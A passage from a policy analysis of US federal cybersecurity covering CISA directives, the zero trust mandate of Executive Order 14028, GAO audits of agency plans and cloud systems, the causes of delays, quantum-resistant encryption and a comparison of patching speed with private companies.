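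Neither directive required much new equipment, so the purchase price explains little. The cloud settings can be more disruptive. Blocking an outdated login method may cut off an old scanner or an application that nobody has maintained for years, and a new login rule affects every employee. DMARC carries a similar risk, because an agency might block its own newsletter. But BOD 18-01 let agencies start by monitoring their email and gave them most of a year to find such problems before they had to reject any messages. BOD 25-01 gave them about six months to make a much longer list of changes.

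Better enforcement would still help, especially with tedious work that few people see. FedRAMP's response to the 2026 patching directive is an example. FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory for cloud companies in June 2027, with a grace period until 2028. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP moved the date up to December 7, 2026. Companies that don't follow the rules after March 7, 2027 will lose their certification, and with it their ability to sell to much of the government.

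CISA can't do anything similar to an agency. The government can't reasonably close the Social Security Administration for leaving an old login method switched on, and a fine would only move public money from one account to another. Realistic penalties target people and budgets, such as calling in a deputy secretary to explain the delay or withholding money for new projects until the old systems comply. OMB has used both, but CISA doesn't have the power to impose them. CISA could publish each agency's score, at least for requirements where doing so wouldn't help attackers, and the email directive suggests that this alone might improve compliance a good deal.

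## The zero trust mandate of Executive Order 14028

Zero trust is broader than CISA's directives, which each deal with one kind of weakness, such as unpatched servers or forged email. It is a way of designing the whole network on the assumption that an intruder will get in somewhere. In May 2021, President Biden ordered civilian agencies to start moving to it, and OMB later gave them goals to reach by the end of September 2024. Agencies have written many plans since then, but there is little public evidence of how far they have rebuilt their networks.

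### One file, two designs

Suppose an analyst working from home for a benefits agency wants to open a spreadsheet of claims. Under the older design, known as perimeter security, she connects to the agency's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that ends inside the agency's network. The VPN checks her login once. After that, the agency treats her laptop as trusted and lets it send traffic to almost any server on the network, including the payroll system and a forgotten test machine. The file server checks that her account may open the folder and sends her the spreadsheet.

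Under zero trust, it makes no difference whether she is inside the network. GAO described how such a system works in a November 2022 report on the Secret Service, using a design by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A "policy enforcement point" acts as a gate, and a "policy decision point" decides whether to open it. The analyst's request might go like this:

1. She logs in to the claims application itself, and the enforcement point holds her request.
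2. The decision point collects what the agency knows about her and her laptop. This can include her role, whether the laptop has its patches, how she usually behaves, and current warnings about attacks.
3. A trust algorithm, which is a set of rules for weighing this information, grants or refuses access.
4. If the answer is yes, the enforcement point opens a connection to the claims application and to nothing else. It keeps monitoring the connection and can cut it off, for instance if the laptop shows signs of infection.

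If she then wants a payroll record, the process starts again.

Suppose a hacker has stolen the analyst's username and password. In the perimeter design, if the VPN accepts them, the hacker can open every file that she can. The hacker can also contact all the other servers and look for one with an unpatched flaw or a weak password. Some traffic inside the network may be unencrypted, which could expose other people's passwords. The hacker can use each new machine or account to reach more of the network, which is called lateral movement. The second OPM intruder began with one contractor's login and ended up with background files, personnel records and fingerprints.

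In a mature zero trust network, a hacker can't log in with only an analyst's stolen password, because applications also require a card or security key and a laptop that the agency recognizes. A more capable hacker could take over the analyst's laptop, wait for her to log in, and get her files, but still couldn't connect to servers she has no reason to use. If the agency runs 300 applications and she uses eight, the hacker can directly attack only those eight.

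The damage still depends on what the account can reach, so zero trust helps much less if the agency has given the analyst far more access than she needs. It also does little against a hacker who takes over the central login system, since every access decision relies on that system. The decision point also needs accurate information, and can't verify that a laptop has its patches if the laptop is missing from the inventory.

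### The order and the strategy

Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, five months after FireEye exposed the SolarWinds campaign. The order's third section deals with agencies' own networks, while other sections cover software suppliers, information sharing and event logs (*Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, Federal Register, 2021). Each agency head had 60 days to write a plan and schedule for adopting zero trust. Agencies had 180 days, until November 8, 2021, to adopt multifactor authentication and encrypt data in storage and in transit. Civilian agencies had to report their progress every 60 days until they finished, and those that missed the November deadline had to explain why in writing.

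The agencies' plans were due in July 2021, but OMB did not publish its final strategy until January 26, 2022. The strategy, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (M-22-09; Young, 2022), gave agencies another 60 days to revise their plans. It follows a CISA model that divides the work into five areas, called pillars.

| Area | Main tasks | Earlier dates |
|---|---|---|
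| Identity | Run central login systems; require phishing-resistant logins for staff, contractors and partners; check at least one fact about the device | By January 2023, stop requiring special characters and regular password changes |
| Devices | Keep a complete inventory through CDM; deploy endpoint detection and response widely | Set in a separate OMB memo on endpoint detection |
| Networks | Encrypt web traffic and address lookups, even inside the agency; plan how to isolate applications from one another | Isolation plan due by late March 2022 |
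| Applications | Test them thoroughly, partly through outside firms; welcome reports of flaws from the public | Accept such reports by September 2022; open one internal system to the internet by January 2023 |
| Data | Label sensitive documents and monitor their sharing; log attempts to decrypt cloud data; meet OMB's event-logging rules | First set of labels by late May 2022 |

The final deadline for the strategy's goals was the end of fiscal year 2024, on September 30, 2024.

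Several of the tasks address weaknesses that agencies had already run into. Young required each application to check for a second factor, because a check at the edge of the network doesn't protect the systems behind it. OPM had made that mistake after its breach, when it required a card to get onto the network but still let employees open some applications with a password. Young also required agencies to drop the password rules because they had long been known to produce weaker passwords. An employee who must change a password every few months is likely to pick a predictable one.

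The security strategy required each agency to take the seemingly strange step of opening an internal system to the internet. The agency had to choose at least one system that required a login, was not yet accessible from outside, and fell into the government's middle category for sensitivity. It then had a year to let staff use the system fully and safely without a VPN. This forced the agency to find out whether the application's own defenses were adequate. If it succeeded, the agency would also have a working example to copy.

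The cloud task is a precaution against a hacker who has taken over an application. Encryption doesn't help in that case, because the application can decrypt its own data. Young therefore required a separate system to manage the encryption keys and record every attempt to use them, so that investigators would have a reliable list of what the hacker had opened.

The strategy was less demanding on isolation, the part that does most to limit lateral movement. By the 2024 deadline, agencies had to have started dividing their networks under a plan, but they did not have to finish. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), the memo's official web page, gives the goal as "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity". An agency could therefore have met the deadline even if a hacker with one stolen account could still reach much of its network.

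Agencies also set much of their own timetable. The memo ends with a list of 19 tasks, and for ten of them, including phishing-resistant logins and encrypted web traffic, the only instruction on timing is to put the task in the agency's plan. This was partly sensible, because an agency with hundreds of old applications needs longer than one that moved to the cloud years ago. But it left outsiders with few intermediate dates for checking progress.

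Money also arrived late. Young told agencies to pay for the work in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 out of existing budgets or from sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to systems across government. The first year for which agencies had to send OMB a full budget estimate under the new strategy was fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, 12 months before the deadline. The fund did help some agencies sooner, with substantial zero trust awards in 2022 to the Education Department, the General Services Administration and OPM, according to MeriTalk.

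In a 2024 report on the executive order, GAO said agencies' chief information security officers had identified problems including uncertain funding and a focus on compliance over resilience (the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it). The order was supposed to help with both problems.

### "The high 90 percent range"

In September 2024, weeks before the deadline, the federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said at a security conference that the 24 largest agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range". Across all agencies, completion had risen from 81 to 87 percent. MeriTalk noted that she did not explain precisely what the percentages measured.

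Her figures would be very hard to believe if "completion" meant working defenses. The data area included OMB's logging rules, and a year earlier most large agencies were at the lowest logging tier. In 2025, nearly all large agencies had yet to finish CDM's work on network security and data protection, and most civilian agencies missed CISA's deadline for cloud settings.

But those measures gave no credit for partial success, so they make agencies look worse than they were. Martorana may well have been counting tasks from agencies' plans, so her figures could be accurate but a poor measure of security. An agency that had finished 18 of the memo's 19 tasks would be 95 percent done, even if the missing task was phishing-resistant logins. Without a definition of her percentages, we can't tell from them whether agencies met the deadline.

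Sean Connelly, who led CISA's zero trust work before he joined the security company Zscaler, was more impressed. He told MeriTalk that Martorana's figures were a good sign, particularly for the identity and network areas. He credited pressure from the national security adviser's team, which had raised the subject with senior officials in the departments. Connelly has a commercial interest in the subject because Zscaler sells zero trust products. But his explanation fits the 2015 cyber sprint, when attention from deputy secretaries got agencies to make staff use cards they had already been issued. He also expected some agencies to keep struggling as long as their critical systems ran on old technology. Senior officials can order staff to use a card much more easily than they can get a decades-old application rewritten.

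In its July 2024 memo on budget priorities, the White House gave about 100 agencies 120 days to send in updates. These were due in early November, five weeks after the zero trust deadline. MeriTalk warned at the time that the results might not be public.

### What the next administration changed

Biden issued a second cybersecurity order, Executive Order 14144, four days before he left office in January 2025. It built on Executive Order 14028, his 2021 order, according to the text published by GovInfo. In June 2025, President Trump cut parts of the second order with Executive Order 14306, including passages in its sections on software suppliers and federal systems. The Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) shows that he amended the January 2025 order and an older one on sanctions but did not revoke Executive Order 14028, which left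 the instruction to plan for zero trust in place.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), earlier administrations had tried to concentrate responsibility for cybersecurity in the federal government, while the new order moved some of it to industry or dropped it. The rules for software suppliers changed in much this way. In early 2026, OMB withdrew two Biden-era memos that had set common requirements for the software agencies buy, and left each agency to judge the risks for itself (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026).

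It fits zero trust less well. OMB replaced the logging rules that formed part of the data area, but agencies still have to keep logs. *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA published another guide in its "Journey to Zero Trust" series in June 2026. The guide covers secure access service edge, which delivers network connections and security checks together as a cloud service. In the summer of 2026, GAO was still measuring agencies against OMB's zero trust guidance.

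The mandate has lost its urgency, however. The 2024 deadline has passed, and Trump's order neither mentions zero trust nor sets a new date for it. The order's closest provision is an instruction to OMB to issue guidance within three years on adapting "modern practices and architectures", which could come as late as 2028. The Defense Department, by contrast, is working toward a 2027 zero trust deadline, according to a GAO review of its business systems.

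### GAO's audit of 22 agencies

GAO published the most thorough public check of the civilian effort on November 18, 2026. It compared the zero trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies, as of August 2026, with selected guidance from OMB and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and interviewed officials. Among other things, the guidance asks each agency to identify the users and other actors that request access to its network, identify its assets, assign responsibilities, and describe how it will carry out its plan.

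Twenty of the 22 agencies had fully developed plans, and NASA had a partial one. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had no department-wide plan. Only five agencies had addressed all the guidance that GAO selected. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) lists them as Labor, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration.

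The other 17 agencies vary widely. GAO made the same single recommendation to the Energy and Education Departments, that their plans fully identify the actors on their networks. It made four recommendations to the Commerce Department and six to HHS. Counting Energy and HHS alike as agencies that fell short hides most of this difference.

OMB also asked agencies to record how mature zero trust is on each of their high-value assets and high-impact systems, where a breach would do the most damage. This requirement comes closer to measuring progress. Almost two years after the deadline, 13 agencies had done this fully, six partly and three not at all, so nine of the 22 (41 percent) lacked a complete record. Homeland Security was one of the nine, although the scale for rating maturity comes from CISA, an agency within the department.

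An agency without this record may still have strong defenses, but its leaders can't easily tell which important systems lag behind. GAO argued that they may also struggle to plan for the money and staff they need. According to GAO, agencies cited limited staffing and funding among their reasons for falling short. Thirteen of the 17 agencies agreed with the recommendations. The Small Business Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior neither agreed nor disagreed.

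HHS officials told GAO that they have not written a central zero trust plan because the department is large and federated, so they track progress across its component agencies using CISA's maturity model. Their argument has some merit. The department includes the Indian Health Service, which runs hospitals and clinics, as well as agencies that regulate drugs and pay medical bills, and a single plan for all of them could easily be too vague to use. None of GAO's six recommendations to HHS concerns recording maturity, so the department had apparently recorded its own, which some agencies with complete plans had not done.

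Even so, the defense is only partly convincing. Veterans Affairs and Transportation also have large, varied components, and both satisfied GAO. The 2021 order made the head of each agency responsible for planning. A hacker who gets into one component may also be able to reach another through shared systems, which no single component can prevent alone. GAO also found that HHS had not fully identified the users or assets on its networks, which it would need to do under any approach. GAO's 2020 audit of CDM found that the Indian Health Service had trouble with this.

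### Plans compared with guidance

GAO assessed plans and other documents. It did not attack the agencies' networks, try a stolen account, or measure how many applications check each request. An agency could therefore be among the five with an excellent plan it had barely carried out, or among the 17 because its plan lacked a section, even if it had isolated nearly all its systems.

Bracken's headline, that five agencies had "fully adopted" zero trust measures, therefore overstates what GAO found. His opening errs in the other direction by describing the audit as showing that the government is good at making plans but poor at implementing them. GAO's comparison of plans with guidance can't establish that, though it may well be true, and the records on logs and cloud settings suggest the same. On implementation, GAO noted only that agencies "continue to implement zero trust on their systems".

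GAO wrote in its summary that the other 17 agencies "are at a higher risk of cyberattacks", which goes somewhat further than its evidence. Poor planning probably makes an agency less secure on average. But for an agency like Education, with one recommendation about identifying users, the extra risk could be very small compared with differences that GAO did not examine.

OMB wanted revised plans by late March 2022. According to the audit, HHS still had no department-wide plan in August 2026, so a rough estimate of its deadline lag for the plan alone is more than four years. The deadline lag for adopting zero trust is unknown, because no public source gives the share of systems that met the 2024 goals on any date.

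Red-team exercises would provide better evidence. Testers could start with one ordinary employee's account at each agency, record how many systems they could reach, and repeat the test a year later. Few federal systems went through any red-team exercise in fiscal year 2022.

### The Secret Service's four milestones

In its 2022 report, GAO looked more closely at the Secret Service, the part of Homeland Security that protects the president and investigates financial crime. When GAO asked for the agency's zero trust plan in November 2021, the agency supplied one with four milestones: assess its own systems against CISA's draft model, adopt a vendor's cloud services, improve its event logs, and move to internet protocol version 6 (IPv6), the newer system of internet addresses. GAO interviewed staff, read documents, and inspected settings on the agency's cloud services, email and public servers,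 but left out classified systems.

By November 2022, the Secret Service had finished rating itself on 31 functions as "traditional", "advanced" or "optimal". It had made progress on cloud services and logging. It had a plan for moving to IPv6, the newer internet addressing standard, but had not met OMB's requirements for its public-facing systems, even though OMB had issued guidance on the transition as early as September 2010.

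The plan was also incomplete. The Secret Service wrote it before OMB published M-22-09, so the four milestones did not cover all the tasks that OMB later required. Staff were already working on other tasks from the strategy, but ten months after it came out, the agency had still not added them to the plan. Managers therefore had no single document that showed all the work under way.

GAO made two recommendations, and Homeland Security accepted both. The Secret Service carried out one by updating its plan, which GAO confirmed in January 2023, about two months after the report. The other, to finish the move to IPv6, was still open in January 2026 because the agency had not given GAO enough evidence to close it. That was more than three years after the report and 15 years after OMB's 2010 guidance.

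The agency updated a document in a couple of months but took years to change its public systems. This is a reason to interpret the 2026 audit carefully, since many of its 40 recommendations are also for agencies to update a plan. Agencies could close most of those in a few months without making a stolen account any less useful to an attacker.

However, the IPv6 delay is weak evidence about whether the Secret Service has zero trust. IPv6 may bring extra security features, as GAO pointed out, but it doesn't control who can open a file. Young's strategy treats the two as separate projects and warns agencies not to let the move to IPv6 slow down zero trust. The Secret Service could have strict checks on every application and still have this recommendation open.

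## Why agencies fall behind

Agencies that miss a security deadline usually give auditors the same reasons: old technology, too little money and too few people. Critics in Congress more often blame agency leaders, as House Republicans did after the OPM breach. Both sides have evidence, but it tends to come from different kinds of security work. A determined deputy secretary can get a department to stop accepting passwords within weeks, but can't get patches for a system if the manufacturer has stopped making them.

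### Systems too old to fix

Companies write security tools for the operating systems that most of their customers use, so endpoint detection software may not run on a machine from the 1980s. An application that old may also be unable to read a smart card or produce logs in a usable format, and changing it means finding a programmer who knows the language and won't break anything.

GAO asked 24 large agencies, including the Defense Department, to name the three old systems they most needed to replace (*Information Technology*, 2025). It then scored the 69 systems they named on attributes such as age, running costs and security risk. The 11 worst were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known vulnerabilities. One of them, a 51-year-old system at the Environmental Protection Agency, had flaws that the agency could not fix without modernizing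 the system, a project it expects to finish in December 2028.

A system's age alone is a poor guide to its risk. The oldest of the 11 systems, at the Defense Department, still had supported hardware and software, while the youngest, at the Interior Department, did not. Three of the four systems that had lost support had complete modernization plans, compared with none of the other seven. The sample is small, but it suggests that agencies plan properly when the end of manufacturer support forces them to.

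Even then, replacement takes a long time. GAO made a similar list of ten systems in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of them, and four reappeared on the 2025 list. Projects also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the age of the technology. *VA's benefits system overhaul is running into some familiar problems* (Graham, 2026) reports on an audit that found gaps in planning, cost estimates and oversight at Veterans Affairs. OMB is partly to blame for the general delay, because GAO asked it nearly a decade ago to make agencies identify the systems they need to replace, and as of July 2025 it had not done so.

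But most federal technology isn't this old. In January 2023, GAO counted about 33 percent of the applications at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as legacy, along with 23 percent of its software and 8 percent of its hardware, according to Federal Times' *Federal agencies stymied by ancient IT infrastructure, staffing woes* (2023). Even at the IRS, which is notorious for its old systems, two-thirds of the applications were newer. Old systems can explain why a department fails an all-or-nothing test such as the 2021 logging tiers, but not why an agency neglects the rest of its network.

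### Yearly budgets and stopgaps

The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report that about 80 percent of it goes to running existing systems. That includes some security work, such as patching servers, but only about $20 billion is left for anything new. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said in GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that the government has been putting off modernization. Each replacement that an agency postpones adds to its future running costs.

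Congress makes planning harder by passing budgets late. When it hasn't agreed on a budget by October 1, it usually passes a stopgap, under which agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate and can't start new projects. *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* (Edwards, 2026) describes the current one, which covers roughly the first ten weeks of fiscal year 2027. An agency that planned to start a new security project in October would normally have to wait until at least mid-December, and longer if Congress passes another stopgap.

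The Technology Modernization Fund is supposed to help by paying for upgrades outside the normal budget cycle. It was due to expire in September 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985* urged Congress to pass a bill renewing it. The stopgap funding bill temporarily extended both the fund and the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which includes EINSTEIN (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The fund is also very small. Its four newest investments total $83 million, about 0.4 percent of the $20 billion, and are for faster permitting and artificial intelligence (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*).

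In 2022, Congress gave the IRS a large sum that it can spend until 2031. By September 2026, the agency had spent 64 percent of it and still had $8.6 billion for technology and operations support, according to FedScoop's *Inflation Reduction Act funds dwindling, but IRS still has billions for tech* (2026). The unspent balance isn't itself a failure, because the money was meant to last. But the Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, had two systems on GAO's 2025 list, aged 59 and 51, and neither had a complete plan. GAO withheld the systems' names, so they may not belong to the IRS. If they do, a lack of money is unlikely to explain why they still didn't have complete plans three years after the funding arrived.

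### Hiring, pay and the cuts at CISA

Most federal employees are on a government-wide pay scale with a legal ceiling, so a manager hiring a good security engineer can't simply match a company's offer. Congress has allowed exceptions, and Homeland Security launched a separate pay system for security specialists in 2021. Agencies also need people with rare skills. Both Treasury systems on GAO's list use COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer programmers know, and agencies need cryptographers and cloud engineers to meet newer security requirements.

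Staff shortages appear in nearly every audit of federal security. They are a convenient excuse, because an auditor can rarely prove that an agency had enough people, but some cases are specific. The Indian Health Service, for example, lacked the staff to re-enter its device records for CDM.

CISA, which is supposed to help agencies that lack their own experts, lost about a thousand people in 2025, roughly a third of its staff. Its director, Jen Easterly, left that January, and acting directors ran the agency for the rest of the year. The White House's latest budget request would shrink the agency further, although some of the positions it would cut may already be empty.

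The harm these cuts have done to other agencies is hard to measure because many of the problems are older. Agencies were waiting for CDM guidance, for example, long before the CISA staff cuts. Homeland Security missed several of its 2026 target dates for improving the program, but that year's shutdown may be part of the reason. CISA still published its logging guidance on time and wrote a complicated new patching directive, so it can evidently still issue rules with fewer staff. The cuts have probably done more damage to slower work, such as helping an agency clean up its device records, though there is no good public measure of that.

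### Approved lists and weak contracts

Purchasing rules can delay a security upgrade even when an agency has the money. Federal agencies may buy equipment that controls entry to buildings, such as card readers, only from an approved list (GSA, 2026). A General Services Administration laboratory tests each product before it is listed. The laboratory is only starting to test for encryption that can resist quantum computers, so an agency that needs new card readers now may have to install ones that it will later replace.

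The list has advantages too. One laboratory can test a card reader properly, whereas a hundred agencies choosing on their own would mostly have to rely on the vendor's claims. FedRAMP similarly vets cloud services, and companies have long complained that its approval process is complex, expensive and unpredictable. In March 2025 the General Services Administration began a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, intended to cut approval times by up to half. It had completed 12 pilot approvals by September 2025, all for systems where a breach would do limited harm. Agencies are due to switch to the new process by September 2027.

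Despite this caution before buying, agencies often ask too little of a company afterward. In 2024, GAO found that 11 of 24 large agencies had no guidance requiring clear performance measures in their cloud contracts, and 17 had no language requiring a plan for when a company falls short. By April 2026, agencies had not fully carried out 12 of GAO's 17 recommendations on this. Agencies could write better contracts without Congress changing any purchasing rules, so this delay is mostly their own fault.

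### Departments made up of smaller agencies

A department's chief information officer is responsible for security across the department, but its component agencies often run their own networks with their own staff, so department officials may know little about those networks. For one Commerce Department system, the Census Bureau, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration each manage their own hardware. When GAO asked whether the manufacturers still supported that hardware, Commerce officials did not know about the Census Bureau's.

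OMB has recognized the problem. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), its June 2026 order on encryption, makes leaders in an agency's front office and in each component responsible for the work, along with the chief information officer and security chief. This could help, since a component's head usually controls the staff and money that the chief information officer needs. But sharing responsibility so widely makes it easier for each person to blame the others, unless OMB is willing to question specific officials about specific systems.

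The Transportation Department's zero trust plan showed that having many components doesn't make delay inevitable. One of the department's systems was among the four on GAO's list that had lost support, but the department did very well in GAO's 2026 audit of cloud security.

### Eight cloud systems

In that audit, published in June 2026, GAO examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies: State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. It checked whether the agencies monitored the systems continuously, had procedures for responding to incidents, and had contracts that set measurable standards for the cloud company. Both of Transportation's systems and one of State's passed all three checks. The other five passed only in part.

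GAO chose the agencies partly at random, but four are too few to represent the government. The audit is more useful for testing explanations of why agencies fall behind. Cloud providers maintain much of the underlying technology, so obsolete hardware is a poor explanation for the missing security steps. Several of those steps were also cheap, such as reading the security reports the provider already sends or writing down whom to call after a breach.

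The State Department's staff reviewed the cloud provider's security reports for one system but could not show that they had done so for another, even though both systems were under the same budget, pay scale and chief information officer. Someone had apparently lost track of the second system's reviews. Officials said that they did not hold the usual monthly meetings with its provider and that a reorganization had moved the teams responsible. They promised more information but never sent it.

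GAO gave agencies credit only for what they could document, which may make some look worse than they were. Veterans Affairs requires its staff to collect logs from every cloud system and told GAO that it reviews its systems monthly, but it provided no evidence of collecting or reviewing the logs. It may have done the work without keeping proof. The Small Business Administration had written plans for managing vulnerabilities in both of its systems but could not produce a report from a scanning tool. This is more worrying than a missing signature, because a working scanner produces reports automatically.

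Rules that rely on documents can also reward the wrong work. Staff with a week before an audit can finish a plan more easily than they can repair a server, and the plan may earn the agency more credit. Agencies that publish scores for their own projects face a similar temptation. In October 2026, GAO's *IT Dashboard* found that selected agencies had not fully considered risks when rating their technology investments for a public website. Public scores did help a great deal with forged email, where outsiders could check them.

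### A new requirement with a distant threat

Quantum-resistant encryption is a good test of these explanations because the requirement is fairly new. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve some of them. Nobody is known to have built one, but most industry experts expect that somebody will, possibly as soon as the 2030s. An adversary can copy encrypted files now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can do it, so information that must stay secret for decades is already at risk.

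In 2022, OMB told agencies to prepare for quantum computers that could break their encryption. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) examined whether 24 large agencies had listed the systems that use vulnerable encryption, worked out what replacing it would cost, and tested the new methods. None had fully done all three, and FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reports that only one had fully done any of them.

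The result is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because many agencies had made partial progress and the Office of the National Cyber Director told GAO it expected the lists to become more detailed each year. GAO's evidence also ends in September 2025, because turning the sensitive report into a public one took a year. Still, most lists left out some of the agency's most important systems, which an agency would normally list first.

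Agencies lacked cryptography experts and automated tools for finding encryption inside software when recording what encryption they use, and one department had to search more than 4 million devices. Smaller agencies have less to search but often lack staff, money and expertise, according to GovCIO Media's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*. Old technology can't be the main reason agencies fall behind, because they don't have to replace a system to record what encryption it uses.

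Lack of money is a weaker explanation at this stage. In 2024, OMB estimated that moving priority systems to the new encryption would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That is around $700 million a year, less than 1 percent of federal technology spending, and listing the systems should cost only a fraction of that. The estimate may well be too low, since most agencies had not properly worked out their own costs, but the government could afford even three times as much if it made the work a priority.

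Low priority probably explains much of the remaining delay. No agency has yet suffered an embarrassing quantum attack by foreign spies, and officials with urgent flaws to patch will reasonably put off a danger that may be ten years away. The White House seems to have done the same. GAO found that the executive branch had comprehensively assessed the risk to critical infrastructure, such as power and water, but not to its own agencies' systems.

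Vought's order sets more definite dates for the work. Agencies' plans were due on October 22, 2026. Agencies must deal with as much of the risk as feasible by the end of 2030 and finish the remaining systems by 2035. He also told them to prioritize replacing or shutting down systems that can't use the new encryption, which could finally set a deadline for retiring some very old ones. He wrote that agencies had "already identified" the old systems that would be too hard or costly to convert, but GAO's findings make that doubtful.

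### What the faster cases had in common

Comparing the fast and slow cases makes the causes easier to separate. The results measure different things, so only the large differences mean much.

| Task | Result | Did old systems get in the way? | Extra money from outside the agency? | Senior pressure or public scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card logins, 2015 | 42% to 72% of users in a summer | For the remaining users | Little | Yes |
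| Rejecting forged email, 2017–2018 | About 20% to 75% of domains in a year | Rarely | Little | Yes |
| Endpoint detection, 2021–2023 | 16 of 23 agencies reached 80% coverage | On some machines | Yes | Unclear |
| Event logs, 2021–2023 | 3 of 23 agencies reached the top tier | Often | Little | No |
| Cloud settings, 2024–2025 | 14 of 102 agencies on time | Sometimes | Little | No |
| Quantum preparation, 2022–2025 | 0 of 24 agencies | Not for the lists | Little | No |

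Agencies moved quickly on card logins and email without a great increase in money or staff, so a lack of these is unlikely to be the only reason agencies are slow. In both cases they had a narrow task, a deadline, and someone important or the public watching the result. Most also already had the cards they needed for the logins.

Determination also has limits. The cyber sprint stalled when it reached applications that couldn't read login cards, and pressure on the Environmental Protection Agency won't produce patches for its 51-year-old system. Endpoint detection also spread faster than event logging, largely because it was easier to install and CISA helped pay for it.

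Much of the federal delay therefore seems to be neglect that attention from senior officials could end within a year. The rest is engineering work that needs several years of steady funding. Agencies have an incentive to describe neglect as an engineering problem. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the missing step requires buying or rebuilding anything. Reading a cloud company's security reports doesn't, and listing encrypted systems mostly doesn't.

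### Which causes would follow a new project

Old systems are the cause most clearly specific to old civilian bureaucracies. A new federal project could choose supported hardware, record every device from the first day, and require security keys before staff got used to passwords. It would lose some of this advantage if it relied on a parent department's older network for logins or payroll. Divided authority is also mostly inherited, since departments acquired their components over many decades. A new project could have one director who controls its staff, budget and networks, but Congress or the White House would have to set it up that way and resist spreading it across several agencies.

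A new project would face yearly budgets, stopgap funding and shutdowns unless Congress gave it multi-year funding, as it did for the IRS. It would also have to follow the federal pay scale and purchasing rules unless Congress exempted it. A project that the president cares about is more likely to get these exceptions than the Census Bureau is. Classified projects would also follow different security orders.

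Paperwork and fading attention would be harder to avoid. Any project that spends public money has to prove to outsiders that it is secure, and documents are the easiest proof to produce. Senior officials would watch a prominent new project closely at first, but would eventually turn to other emergencies. The cloud audit is a warning because five of the eight systems had gaps despite running on modern services, and some of those gaps came from routine work that nobody could show they had done.

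## Federal agencies compared with private companies

Companies also neglect old systems, skip reviews and lose track of who was supposed to do them. Whether federal agencies are slower than the private sector depends largely on which companies they are compared with. A few technology firms with thousands of engineers are far ahead of nearly everyone else. A typical large company, such as a bank or a hospital chain, often has old systems and partly merged divisions much like those of a federal department. A sample of all organizations also includes dentists' offices and school districts, many of which have no security staff.

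Figures from Veracode, a company that tests software for security flaws, show that the result depends on which organizations are compared. The leading public bodies among its customers fix half of their flaws within 3.3 months, or about 100 days, according to Veracode's *Public Sector Application Risk Accumulates as Security Debt Grows Across Government Systems* (2025). The average for all organizations is 252 days, about two and a half times as long. But the leading public bodies take nearly three times as long as the top performers across all sectors, which need only five weeks according to Cyentia's *2025 State of Software Security* (2025), a summary of Veracode's data.

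Comparing an agency with the leading companies is the right way to judge how much better it could do with the tools available. Judging whether being private makes an organization more secure requires comparing agencies with companies of similar size and age. Comparisons with all organizations are the easiest to find, but they tend to make large agencies look better than they are.

### Patching flaws that attackers already use

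The best direct comparison of federal agencies with other organizations concerns CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), Ben Edwards of Bitsight studied how 1.4 million organizations dealt with these flaws in 2023. Bitsight rates organizations' security by scanning their internet-facing devices from outside, and its scans could detect 195 of the flaws, roughly a fifth of the catalog.

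Some flaws were still open when the study ended, and some devices disappeared from view earlier. Averaging only the other cases would make organizations look faster at fixing flaws than they are. Edwards therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research that includes each case for as long as it can be observed.

Suppose the scans find ten servers with the same flaw. In the first week two of them get the patch, so 80 percent are still open. Two more then drop out of view, which leaves six unpatched servers under observation. Three of those six get the patch in the second week. The estimated share still open is:

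0.8 × (3 ÷ 6) = 0.4, or 40 percent

Repeating this for every period produces a curve that falls as organizations fix the flaw. The median time to fix it is the day the curve reaches 50 percent.

Organizations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalog, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Severity explains part of the gap, since nearly 60 percent of the cataloged flaws were critical and 30 percent of the others were. But organizations also fixed critical flaws in the catalog 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws. Being in the catalog made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity.

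Federal agencies fixed 63 percent more of the cataloged flaws by CISA's deadline than other organizations did, an absolute difference that averaged about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 percent in time and other organizations fixed 34.2 percent.

Edwards concluded that CISA's binding directives were improving agencies' patching. They probably were, but his comparison can't show how much of the difference between agencies and companies the directives caused. The deadlines bind only agencies, so a company that took three weeks to fix a flaw with a one-week deadline broke no rule and may never have looked at the deadline. Federal agencies are also much larger than the average organization, and in Bitsight's data, organizations with more employees fixed flaws faster. Comparing agencies with companies of 10,000 or more employees would probably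 shrink the federal lead and could conceivably reverse it.

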